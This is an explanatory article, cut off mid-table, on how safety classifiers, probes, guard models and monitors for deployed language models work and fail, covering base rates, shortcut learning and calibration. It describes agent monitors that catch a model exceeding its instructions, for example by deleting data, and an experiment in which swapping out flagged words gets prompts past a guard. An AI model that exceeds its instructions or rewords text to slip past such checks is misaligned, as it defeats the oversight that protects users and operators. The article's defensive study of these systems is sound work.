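# How classifiers and text generators fail as parts of AI safety systems

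## What classifiers and generators are, and the three jobs they are given

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to decline harmful requests, and also add automated components that check incoming requests, outgoing answers, and the model's behaviour while it works. Some of these components are classifiers, which return a label or a score from a fixed set, for instance "unsafe" with a probability of 0.93. Others are generators, which return free text, such as a reasoned judgment, a report or a safer version of an answer.

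Developers use classifiers and generators for three jobs. A refusal gate determines whether to block a request or an answer. A router determines which model or reviewer handles a case. A monitor scans conversations or the actions of an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) and flags cases for review.

### One request on its way through a deployed system

A pharmacology student might ask a chatbot how a component of snake venom makes blood pressure collapse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that scientists isolated such components to develop captopril, a drug for hypertension. But the question also borders on toxicology that a developer may want to keep from someone who intends harm.

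Suppose the student is using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast topical classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. This one plausibly does, so it goes on to the slower "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI has trained to place a response in a taxonomy of threats. If the response falls in a high-risk category, the system blocks it. The topical classifier therefore acts as a router and the safety reasoner as a gate. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing each token. When these classifiers predict harmful text, the system pauses the output while a separate check runs, then either resumes the answer or ends it.

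A gate only has to output a decision to stop or go, but the decision has to arrive in time. When an answer reaches the student word by word, the gate has little time to decide, and the opening words are often ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out that the same first half-sentence about making a compound can turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. If the gate waits to see which one follows, it lets part of the procedure through, but if it stops the answer early, it also cuts off the textbook overview.

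If the student had asked Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a flag would have sent the request to another model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results. A flagged biology request goes to Opus 5, a less capable model, and a flagged request about offensive cybersecurity goes to Opus 4.8. The student would see a notice and, usually, an answer. Because this kind of router has to choose a destination, it must identify the type of unsafe request as well as detect that the request is unsafe.

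The student can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation. The classifier is then part of a gate instead of a router, though its score is unchanged. In its API, Anthropic reports a classifier's block and the model's own refusal under the same stop reason, with a separate field that names the classifier responsible. A flag can also trigger a response without blocking anything. On Claude.ai, when a classifier detects signs of suicide or self-harm, Anthropic shows a banner with links to human help.

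Suppose the student now gives Astra a folder of laboratory data and asks it to work through the files as an agent. As it works, OpenAI's misalignment monitor checks the conversation and the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data nobody asked it to delete. If the monitor finds a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the session. In some products the student then sees an explanation and chooses whether to resume, so a monitor's output has to include something a person can act on. A monitor has more time than a gate, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns that the checks can stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

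### Five designs

Components with different designs can do the same job. Five designs are in use or under study, and they differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a classification head | The text | A probability for each label |
| Probe | Activations of the model already at work | A score, at every token if needed |
| Verdict-token guard | Instructions, harm categories and the text | One word, whose probability serves as the score |
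| Generative classifier | The text, paired with each label in turn | How probable the text is under each label |
| Language model that writes free text | A policy or other instructions, and the text | A judgment with reasons, a report or a rewritten answer |

An encoder is a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, h. The classification head is a single layer on top of it. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, softmax(Wh). The matrix W has one row per label, and softmax rescales the results into probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the probability of the correct label across a large set of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier therefore never receives the policy it enforces. It has to infer the policy from examples that people labelled under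 it, and changing the policy means retraining it.

The head works on other networks too. Lenin and colleagues added one to a small language model to estimate, at each token of an answer, the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. Their system stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. It combines these conditions because a single moderate cut-off would stop answers over isolated high scores, while a rule that required a long run of high scores could not catch short harmful answers.

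A probe needs no second network because it uses activations that the main model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) take the activations ψ at a token and calculate σ(Wᵀψ + b), where W and b are numbers learned in training and σ maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. This is a weighted sum, so it adds negligible computation. During training, they average the sums over a sliding window of tokens so that one odd token doesn't get a whole exchange flagged. Each probe is specific to one model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

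To build a verdict-token guard, a developer trains a text generator to answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) show how to get a score from such a guard. Before a language model emits a word, it assigns a raw number to every word in its vocabulary. The score is the probability of "unsafe", calculated as eᵘ/(eᵘ + eˢ), where u and s are the raw numbers for "unsafe" and "safe". If u is 2.0 and s is 0.5, the probability is 0.82. Many guards then name a category of harm, also from a fixed list.

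A generative classifier turns the question round. It compares how probable the text would be if it were unsafe with how probable it would be if it were safe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard of this kind, LLaDA-Guard. The procedure hides some of the words in a prompt or a response, puts the label "unsafe" in view, and measures how much probability the model gives to the words that were really there. It does the same with the label "safe", and averages over several random choices of hidden words. The score is

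log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

If the two terms are −40 and −42, the score is 2. When harmful and harmless texts are equally common, this score corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the text is unsafe. To judge a response, the method hides words only in the response and leaves the prompt visible as context.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the two probabilities were exactly right, no other test with the same rate of false alarms would catch more harmful cases. LLaDA-Guard has only estimates of them, so this guarantee does not apply, and experiments are needed to find out whether the approach is worthwhile. It does take more computation per verdict, because a classifier that scores text under each label needs at least one pass through the network per label, while an encoder needs only one in total.

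In the last design, a language model writes out its judgment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and change the rule the next day by editing the written policy. But OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches up to 2025, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still label content more accurately.

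### Two meanings of "generative"

The word "generative" has different meanings in the AI industry and in statistics. In the AI industry, it usually means that a system produces text. In statistics, a generative classifier models the text and the label together, while a discriminative classifier models only the label given the text. Kasa and colleagues trace this distinction to Bradley Efron's 1975 comparison of logistic regression with discriminant analysis.

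The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team, which develops open language models, presents two guards. "Stream Qwen3Guard" has a classification head that scores tokens as they arrive. "Generative Qwen3Guard" follows instructions and writes out a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category of harm. Despite the second guard's name, neither is generative in the statistical sense, because both estimate the probability of a label given a text. The second is a verdict-token guard, a text generator doing a discriminative job.

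A verdict-token guard can differ from a true generative classifier only in where the label stands. A model that predicts a label placed after the text computes p(label | text), while one that scores the text following a label computes p(text | label). Kasa and colleagues tested both arrangements with otherwise similar networks, and call the version with the label at the end "pseudo-generative" because its training still covers the whole text. Lek and colleagues note that their own method reduces to an ordinary verdict-token guard if the verdict is the only hidden word. The choice affects what the model has to learn. A guard trained only to predict the verdict can rely on a few telltale words, which researchers call shortcut learning, while a generative classifier has to account for every word it scores.

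The kinds of error a component can make, though, depend more on what it outputs than on the kind of model it was built from. A generative classifier models text but does not write any. A score of 0.97 may be badly wrong, and may also express more certainty than the evidence supports (a failure of calibration). But it cannot contain a fabrication, such as an invented quotation or a nonexistent rule, as free text can. The same network can be a classifier in one role and a generator in another. Lek and colleagues also use their classifier to rewrite unsafe prompts into safe ones, and in that role it can make a generator's errors. A component like gpt-oss-safeguard can make both kinds of error in the same role. It can attach the wrong label, or support the right label with a reason that the policy does not contain.

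### A million exchanges, a hundred of them harmful

A component in any of the three jobs has to act on some cases and leave others alone. If it returns a score, it acts when the score is above a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. Cases that score between them go to a language model that is more expensive to run, so the share of such cases determines the extra cost. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

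Suppose a million exchanges pass through a component and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of exchanges that are harmful, is then 0.01%. If the component flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges, its recall is 95%, and the five it misses are false negatives. If it also flags one in a thousand of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, those flags are false positives, and its false positive rate is 0.1%.

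| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Of roughly 1,095 flags, 95 are right. That share, called the precision, is only 8.7%, even though the component is excellent by most standards.

The rates are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In a trial that ran without blocking anyone, their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. That is 500 flags per million exchanges instead of 3,800. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the worked case, precision would be at most 20% for the new system and 2.6% for the old one, even if both caught all 100.

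In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When harm is rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. In the worked case, raising recall from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting f to 0.01% instead lifts it to 49%. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives this same false positive rate for the best of its probes on harmless model answers. That is encouraging, though answers from test collections may be easier to recognize as harmless than those in live traffic.

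The formula is also a reason to read benchmark scores with care. Researchers often sum up a guard's performance in one number, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The component in the worked case would score an F1 of 0.97 on a test set in which half the cases are harmful. The same component would score 0.16 on the million exchanges, because a much smaller share of them is harmful.

This arithmetic applies to both classifiers and generators, because it doesn't depend on how the component reaches its verdict. A language model that writes three careful paragraphs about each exchange, with the same recall and false positive rate, raises the same 1,095 flags. About 1,000 of them are still wrong, even though each comes with a written argument. The base rate also affects generative classifiers. A score of 2 meant a probability of 0.88 on the assumption that harmful and harmless texts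 were equally common. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the score has to exceed about 9.2 before a text is more likely to be harmful than harmless.

Developers can, however, change the base rate that a component faces. In a cascade, a component that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. If all 100 harmful exchanges are among the 100,000 passed on, the second stage faces a base rate of 0.1%, and about half its flags would be right if its error rates stayed the same. The actual share would probably be lower, because the first stage has already flagged the harmless exchanges that reach the second, which will probably wrongly flag more of them than it would in ordinary traffic.

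How much the thousand wrong flags matter depends on the classifier's job. If it is a gate, a thousand people get no answer. If it is a monitor, someone has a thousand alarms to read, or a thousand tasks are interrupted. If it is a router, those people may just get a weaker answer, which helps to explain why Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries sent to another model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the announcement and getting the weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, and in the company's tests biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

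## How classifiers learn shortcuts, and whether modelling the text prevents it

A classifier can label nearly all its training examples correctly without learning what makes a text harmful. If most of the harmful examples contain certain words and few of the harmless ones do, the classifier can rely on those words alone. It then makes mistakes when someone uses the words innocently or writes something harmful without them. Researchers call such shortcuts spurious features, in contrast to the core features that determine the label.

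### How the easy examples stop teaching

Discriminative training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss −log p(correct label | text), averaged over the training examples. If the network gives an unsafe example a probability p of being unsafe, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's raw score is −(1 − p), and the example's correction to each weight is proportional to this number. Its size falls from about 0.5 early in training, when p is around 0.5, to 0.01 once p reaches 0.99, so the example then has about one-fiftieth of its earlier effect on the weights. This happens whether the network got to 0.99 from the intent of the request or from one word in it.

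Suppose that 900 of 1,000 unsafe training prompts contain the word "hack", and so do 10 of 1,000 safe ones. The 900 prompts all push the same few weights in the same direction, so the network learns the word quickly. Once it gives each of them a 0.99 probability of being unsafe, up from 0.5, their combined gradient at the output has dropped from 450 to 9. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the 100 unsafe prompts without the word and the 10 safe prompts with it. The network could learn a better rule from these 110 prompts, but a large network can also memorize them. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe the same sequence, in which the shortcut fits the majority of examples, the loss on them flattens out, and the network overfits to the minority for which the shortcut fails.

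A generative classifier trains on a different loss, −log p(text | label), which has a term for every word. No single cue can reduce this loss to zero, because the network can always make the words of a particular text slightly more probable. Li and colleagues measured the gradients during training on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the gradient from the majority group soon vanished, while the gradient from the minority group started high and eventually decayed too. In the generative classifier, the two gradients stayed about equal and even grew slightly. But much of what a network learns from predicting every word is unrelated to toxicity, so a steady gradient doesn't guarantee more accurate classification.

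### Identity terms and dialect

The best-known shortcuts in moderation come from toxicity classifiers of the late 2010s. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes work at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a network that scored the toxicity of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of those containing the word were toxic. A network that had learned nothing else would therefore be right more often than not if it guessed "toxic" whenever the word appeared.

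The network would have had to use the context to get the other 42% right. Its architecture allowed this, but Dixon and colleagues argue that with too little data, there was no error signal to make it do so. The skew varied a lot between terms. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, while "atheist" was no more common in them than overall.

To correct this, the team added 4,620 Wikipedia passages that used the most skewed terms innocently, enlarging the training set of 127,820 comments by less than 4%. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length too. They then tested the network on 77,000 sentences built from templates, such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything". The AUC, which is the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, rose from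 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the gain came from the choice of passages, not the extra data. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. The method's weakness is that somebody has to know which shortcuts to look for, and the team had drawn up its list of 51 identity terms by hand.

Classifiers can also learn to use dialect as a shortcut, and dialect is harder to capture in a list of words. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. A public tool for scoring toxicity gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him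 yesterday" a score of 6%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

In this case, though, the labels were skewed before training. The "offensive" label in the tweet collection had a correlation of 0.42 with the dialect. When Sap and colleagues told new raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were less likely to say it could offend anyone. The average rating fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes").

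In the Wikipedia data, the labels on innocent uses of "gay" were presumably mostly right, and a better training objective might have used them more effectively. But a generative classifier has no protection against the labels in the Twitter data, because its model of "offensive" tweets would accurately learn that many of them are in African American English.

### "Credit card details"

Current guards still take shortcuts, even though they are far larger than these networks and start from language models already trained on a great deal of text. Lek and colleagues took a prompt about credit card details from XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated refusals, and wrote two variants. One moved the phrase "credit card details", and the other tested whether guards notice that the card's owner is fictional. They then revealed each prompt from left to right and recorded the probability of "unsafe" as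 the prompt grew. In the verdict-token guards, the phrase dominated the verdict, and moving it could reverse the verdict. Across all of XSTest, these guards often jumped from low confidence to near certainty at a short fragment. Lek and colleagues' own generative classifier, LLaDA-Guard, moved more gradually.

A sudden jump is not an error if the fragment really is decisive, so these curves are suggestive at best. A second test gives clearer evidence. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and attached each one first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe prompt. A guard that judges the response should return the same verdict both times. With the unsafe prompt, the rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard (another verdict-token guard), and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. These guards were using the prompt as a shortcut to judge the response. A guard that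 does this would penalize a model for politely declining a harmful request.

Two other guards, ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, did better than LLaDA-Guard on this test, with rises of less than half a point. Both are ordinary verdict-token guards, but they use separate instructions for judging prompts and judging responses. So at least one shortcut has a much simpler remedy than changing the kind of classifier.

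### Less data, higher final error

Around 2000, most researchers preferred discriminative classifiers to generative ones because they thought one shouldn't solve a harder problem (modelling the text) on the way to an easier one (predicting the label). Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, showed that generative classifiers could be the better choice when data is scarce.

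"On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers" compares a generative classifier, naive Bayes, with a discriminative one, logistic regression. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word appears in safe and in unsafe texts, and multiplies these frequencies as though the words were independent. Logistic regression gives each word a weight and chooses all the weights together to predict the label. Taking logarithms turns naive Bayes's product into a sum, so both methods add a contribution from each word and compare the total with a threshold. With unlimited data, logistic regression can't do worse than naive Bayes, because it finds the best rule of this form, while naive Bayes finds the one its independence assumption implies.

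With limited data, naive Bayes can outperform logistic regression. If there are n features, logistic regression needs on the order of n examples to get close to its own best performance, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n. Naive Bayes estimates about 2n frequencies, each separately. The chance that a given estimate is off by more than a fixed margin shrinks exponentially with more examples, so a number of examples proportional to log n is enough to keep all the estimates accurate. If the vocabulary grows from a thousand words to a million, n grows a thousandfold but log n only doubles. The proof assumes, roughly, that a good share of the features carry information about the label.

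Ng and Jordan ran both methods on 15 datasets. As they expected, naive Bayes tended to be more accurate with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up and often overtook it as the number of examples grew. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the theory from two labels to many, for a simple linear classifier trained on top of a frozen pretrained network. A probe has the same basic form, so the result may matter for rare harms, for which developers have few labelled examples.

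Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, doubted that the pattern is reliable. They repeated the 15 experiments and saw the crossover in only three of the seven with discrete features. They also simulated data from known distributions. When the data fitted the generative model's assumptions, the generative method did at least as well as logistic regression, even with large training sets. Logistic regression did better with large training sets when the data badly violated those assumptions, and there was no convincing sign that the generative method had learned faster. They concluded that the choice depends on whether one has more reason to trust the model of the label given the features or the model of both together.

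For text, this objection applies to naive Bayes, which wrongly treats words as independent. A modern language model is a much better model of text, so we can't predict from results about naive Bayes how well a generative classifier built from a language model will do.

Kasa and colleagues ran the comparison on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They tested five approaches on nine text datasets, using seven training-set sizes, three network sizes and three random seeds, for a total of 2,835 runs. The best approach depended on both the network size and the amount of training data.

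| Network | Few labelled examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All approaches near chance | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion model best | Encoder overtakes the diffusion model |
| 12 layers | Left-to-right generative model and diffusion model both beat the encoder | Masked language model best |

The encoder is the discriminative classifier. The diffusion model and the masked language model both learn to restore hidden words, which can include the label. The 2001 pattern is clearest in the middle row. With one layer, the generative approaches never became competitive, presumably because such a small network can't model text well enough to help with classification. With 12 layers and plenty of data, the best approach was a hybrid that learns about the text but predicts the label directly.

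Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts at random, and the results were less favourable to generative classifiers. Modelling the text did not by itself make a classifier robust to noise. In the 12-layer networks, the encoder's F1 fell by a tenth when about 32% of the words had been replaced. The left-to-right generative classifier lost as much at 29%, and the diffusion model at 36%. When words were missing instead, the figures were 51%, 38% and 54% respectively.

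Two features of this study limit how far its results apply to guards. All the networks started from random weights, whereas developers build guards on pretrained models. The test texts also came from the same sources as the training texts, so a shortcut that worked in training would usually have worked in the test. For example, one of the nine datasets is the tweet collection that Sap and colleagues examined, where a classifier gets a better score by reproducing the raters' bias against a dialect.

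### What happens when the shortcut stops working

To find out whether a classifier depends on a shortcut, researchers need test data in which the shortcut fails. Li and colleagues used five benchmarks of this kind. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Very few of the blond people are men, so a network can learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. In Camelyon17, the training images of tissue come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. CivilComments, the only text benchmark, uses comments that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Crowdworkers labelled the identities mentioned in the comments, so researchers can calculate accuracy for each group separately.

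Li and colleagues built the generative classifier for CivilComments by training a network to predict comments that each began with a special token for the correct label. The table compares the generative classifiers with standard discriminative training. Depending on the dataset, "hard cases" means the group with the worst results, the new hospital or, for satellite images, the region with the worst results in later years.

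| Benchmark | Standard: ordinary cases | Standard: hard cases | Generative: ordinary cases | Generative: hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs of birds) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

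The generative classifier did better on the hard cases every time, and also on ordinary cases in three of the image benchmarks. The CivilComments result is the most relevant to safety components and the least favourable: accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 8.1 points, but overall accuracy fell by 10.8.

A further experiment on CivilComments helps to explain the gain. Li and colleagues trained the same network with the label at the end of the text instead of the beginning. When trained to predict only the label, it scored 91.4% overall and 35.7% on the worst-served group. Training it to predict the comment's words as well barely changed these scores (91.7% and 35.4%). The benefit appeared only when the network had to predict the words from the label, so learning about the text in general wasn't enough.

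They also tested a simplified case in which they controlled every feature. Each example had one core feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. When the core feature varied little within each label (standard deviation 0.15), a classical generative method gave almost no weight to the shortcut after only 16 training examples, while logistic regression kept relying on it until it had seen thousands of examples. But when they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard cases.

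The generative method favours whichever feature is most consistent, which helps only if that is the core feature. Tissue with a tumour probably looks much the same in every hospital. The worry for safety components is that what makes a request harmful can vary widely between texts, while the words that tend to accompany harmful requests may be quite regular.

### Is the exchange worth it?

Suppose that a platform receives 100,000 comments like those in CivilComments, and that 1,000 of them belong to the worst-served group. Changing from standard training to the generative classifier would prevent 81 errors in that group and cause about 10,900 outside it, or some 134 new errors for each one prevented. If the group made up a tenth of the comments, the ratio would still be about 14 to one. (This assumes that both classifiers serve the same group worst, which need not be so.)

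That is a bad trade-off for a component that checks all traffic, because nearly all traffic is harmless and overall accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. If the errors fell evenly on toxic and harmless comments, the generative classifier would flag about 20% of harmless comments, more than twice the standard classifier's 9%. Both rates would be too high for a refusal gate.

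Li and colleagues also tested a discriminative classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. It scored 58.1% on the worst-served group and 90.1% overall. Balancing the training data achieved more than half of the generative classifier's gain on that group and reduced the overall score by only half a point, less than the generative classifier did.

The opposing argument is that ordinary accuracy is the wrong thing to protect. A safety component will have to handle phrasings, topics and groups of users that its training data barely covered, and some users will deliberately look for those gaps. A classifier that gets 90.6% of ordinary comments right but performs close to chance on one group has a predictable weakness. If its errors on that group are missed threats, each one could matter more than a hundred needless flags, particularly where a flag only leads to a second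 check.

The loss may also shrink with larger, pretrained models. The generative classifier for CivilComments had only 42 million parameters, very few for a language model, and had to learn English from the comments themselves. Li and colleagues found that enlarging it from 15 million parameters improved both figures. LLaDA-Guard is a better test of whether the loss is inherent to the approach, because it has 8 billion parameters and is built on a pretrained model.

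### Where LLaDA-Guard's score comes from

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text x is unsafe is p(x | unsafe) p(unsafe) / p(x), and the probability that it is safe has the same form. Dividing one by the other removes p(x), which nobody knows how to calculate. Taking logarithms then gives

log [p(unsafe | x) / p(safe | x)] = [log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)] + log [p(unsafe) / p(safe)].

The first bracket on the right is LLaDA-Guard's score, s, which measures only the evidence from the text. The last term depends only on the base rate and is zero when safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A verdict-token guard returns the two terms combined, with a base rate it learned from its training data.

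For a response r to a prompt q, the score is log p(r | q, unsafe) − log p(r | q, safe), which contains no term for how suspicious the prompt is. This probably explains why the classifier rarely misclassified safe answers to unsafe prompts.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma says that thresholding this kind of score is the best possible test. To see why, suppose a developer is willing to flag 0.1% of safe texts. Flagging a text x adds p(x | safe) to the fraction of safe texts flagged and p(x | unsafe) to the recall. The developer gets the most recall by flagging the texts with the highest ratio p(x | unsafe) / p(x | safe) first and continuing until the fraction of safe texts flagged reaches 0.1%. Replacing any of these texts with lower-ratio texts that add the same amount to that fraction would reduce recall. Since s is the logarithm of the ratio, this rule is the same as flagging every text whose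 score exceeds a threshold.

The hard part is estimating the two probabilities. Lek and colleagues started from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Their procedure hides h of the m words in a text, adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden words, and multiplies the sum by m/h to scale it up to the whole text. For each label, it averages this estimate over three random sets of hidden words.

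With 15% of the words hidden, a prompt of 20 words has three hidden words. Suppose their log-probabilities add up to −6.0 with "unsafe" in view and −6.3 with "safe" in view. Scaling by 20/3 gives −40 and −42, and the difference is the score of 2 from the earlier example. The scaling thus turns a difference of 0.3 across three words into odds of more than seven to one. The score can depend heavily on which words are hidden, so it makes sense to average over several sets of hidden words. In validation tests, this mainly improved calibration. Even unlimited averaging would not make the result exact, because the method estimates a lower bound on each log-probability, and the two bounds may fall short by different amounts.

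Training used 40,000 labelled examples from two public collections and took less than seven hours on one graphics processor. The loss has two parts:

loss = −log p̂(correct label) + λ × [−log p(text | correct label)].

Here p̂ is the probability computed from the guard's score, σ(s) for "unsafe" and 1 − σ(s) for "safe", and λ sets the weight of the second part, the generative loss. Lek and colleagues included the generative loss because the first part rewards only the gap between the two labels, which the model could achieve while assigning the text a very low probability under both.

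But the first part is a discriminative loss, and its gradient shrinks once the score is confidently right, as in the example with the word "hack". LLaDA-Guard is a hybrid, so its results can't be credited to generative training alone. A cue that sharply separates the labels can still dominate the first part. This effect is limited because the cue has to act through the probabilities of the words in the text, and the second part keeps those probabilities realistic.

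### How well LLaDA-Guard does

Lek and colleagues tested LLaDA-Guard and twelve other guards on seven benchmarks held out of LLaDA-Guard's training. Six mix safe and unsafe texts. The seventh, PHTest, consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The researchers reported F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and AUPRC, which averages precision over all thresholds and so measures how well a guard ranks texts. They also reported expected calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy.

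| Guard | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | Harmless PHTest prompts passed | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 92.7 | 87.9% | 0.0875 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 92.7 | 77.0% | 0.1091 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 94.1 | 80.2% | 0.1384 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 87.3 | 94.8% | 0.0951 |

Unlike on CivilComments, there is no heavy loss of overall accuracy here. LLaDA-Guard has the highest F1 of all the guards, though its lead over WildGuard is too small to mean much. It still flags 12% of the harmless prompts, but it passes many more of them than the two guards closest to it in accuracy, which is what one would expect if it relied less on alarming words.

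LLaDA-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard depends on the threshold. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations with chatbots, LLaDA-Guard has the better F1 (77.6 against 68.9), even though Qwen3Guard ranks the texts more accurately (an AUPRC of 89.8 against 84.5). This is because 0.5 is a poor threshold for Qwen3Guard. A developer with some labelled traffic could move it and would probably recover much of the difference in F1. The calibration figures also need caution, because although LLaDA-Guard's error is well below Qwen3Guard's 0.1384, Llama Guard 3, an ordinary verdict-token guard, comes close to LLaDA-Guard with 0.0951.

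The guards in the table also differ in their underlying models and training data. To isolate the effect of the scoring method, Lek and colleagues used LLaDA-Guard's weights as an ordinary classifier, hiding only the verdict and having the model predict it. The full method had a higher F1 on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.9 points on prompts and by 7.7 and 8.8 points on the two sets of responses. But the weights had been trained to predict text from a label, the reverse of what the classifier had to do. A fairer comparison would use the same base model, trained from the start to give verdicts on the same 40,000 examples.

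When a score is built from individual words, developers can also look for shortcuts by hiding one word at a time and recalculating the score to see which words pushed a text towards "unsafe". Lek and colleagues tested this method by replacing the words it picked out, a few at a time, and checking whether Qwen3Guard classified the new prompt as safe. With the most replacements they allowed, Qwen3Guard classified 60.7% of the prompts as safe, compared with 52.1% when they chose the words using WildGuard's attention (the weight it places on each word). Since Qwen3Guard also reacts to alarming phrases, some prompts may have passed only because the alarming phrase was gone.

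The benchmarks were all in English and used a single fixed division into safe and unsafe, so they don't show how well the method works for other languages or a platform's own rules. The method also takes more compute than a verdict-token guard, which typically needs one pass per exchange. With two labels and three sets of hidden words, it needs six passes through an 8-billion-parameter network. If a first stage forwarded only 10% of traffic to it, as in Anthropic's cascade, a million exchanges would require 600,000 of these passes instead of six million, fewer than the million a single-pass guard of the same size would need to check everything.

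## When a score stops meaning what it says

As Qwen3Guard's results on ToxicChat illustrate, a guard can put texts in nearly the right order and still attach the wrong numbers to them.

Calibration is the match between those numbers and observed frequencies. If a guard is calibrated, 80% of the texts to which it gives a 0.80 probability of harm are harmful. Researchers usually test a slightly different form of this. The guard predicts a label ŷ with confidence p̂, and it is calibrated if

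P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p

for every p, where y is the true label. A test set contains few texts at any exact score, so researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Here N is the number of verdicts, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, acc the share of them that are correct, and conf their average confidence. Suppose a guard has given 1,000 verdicts:

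| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
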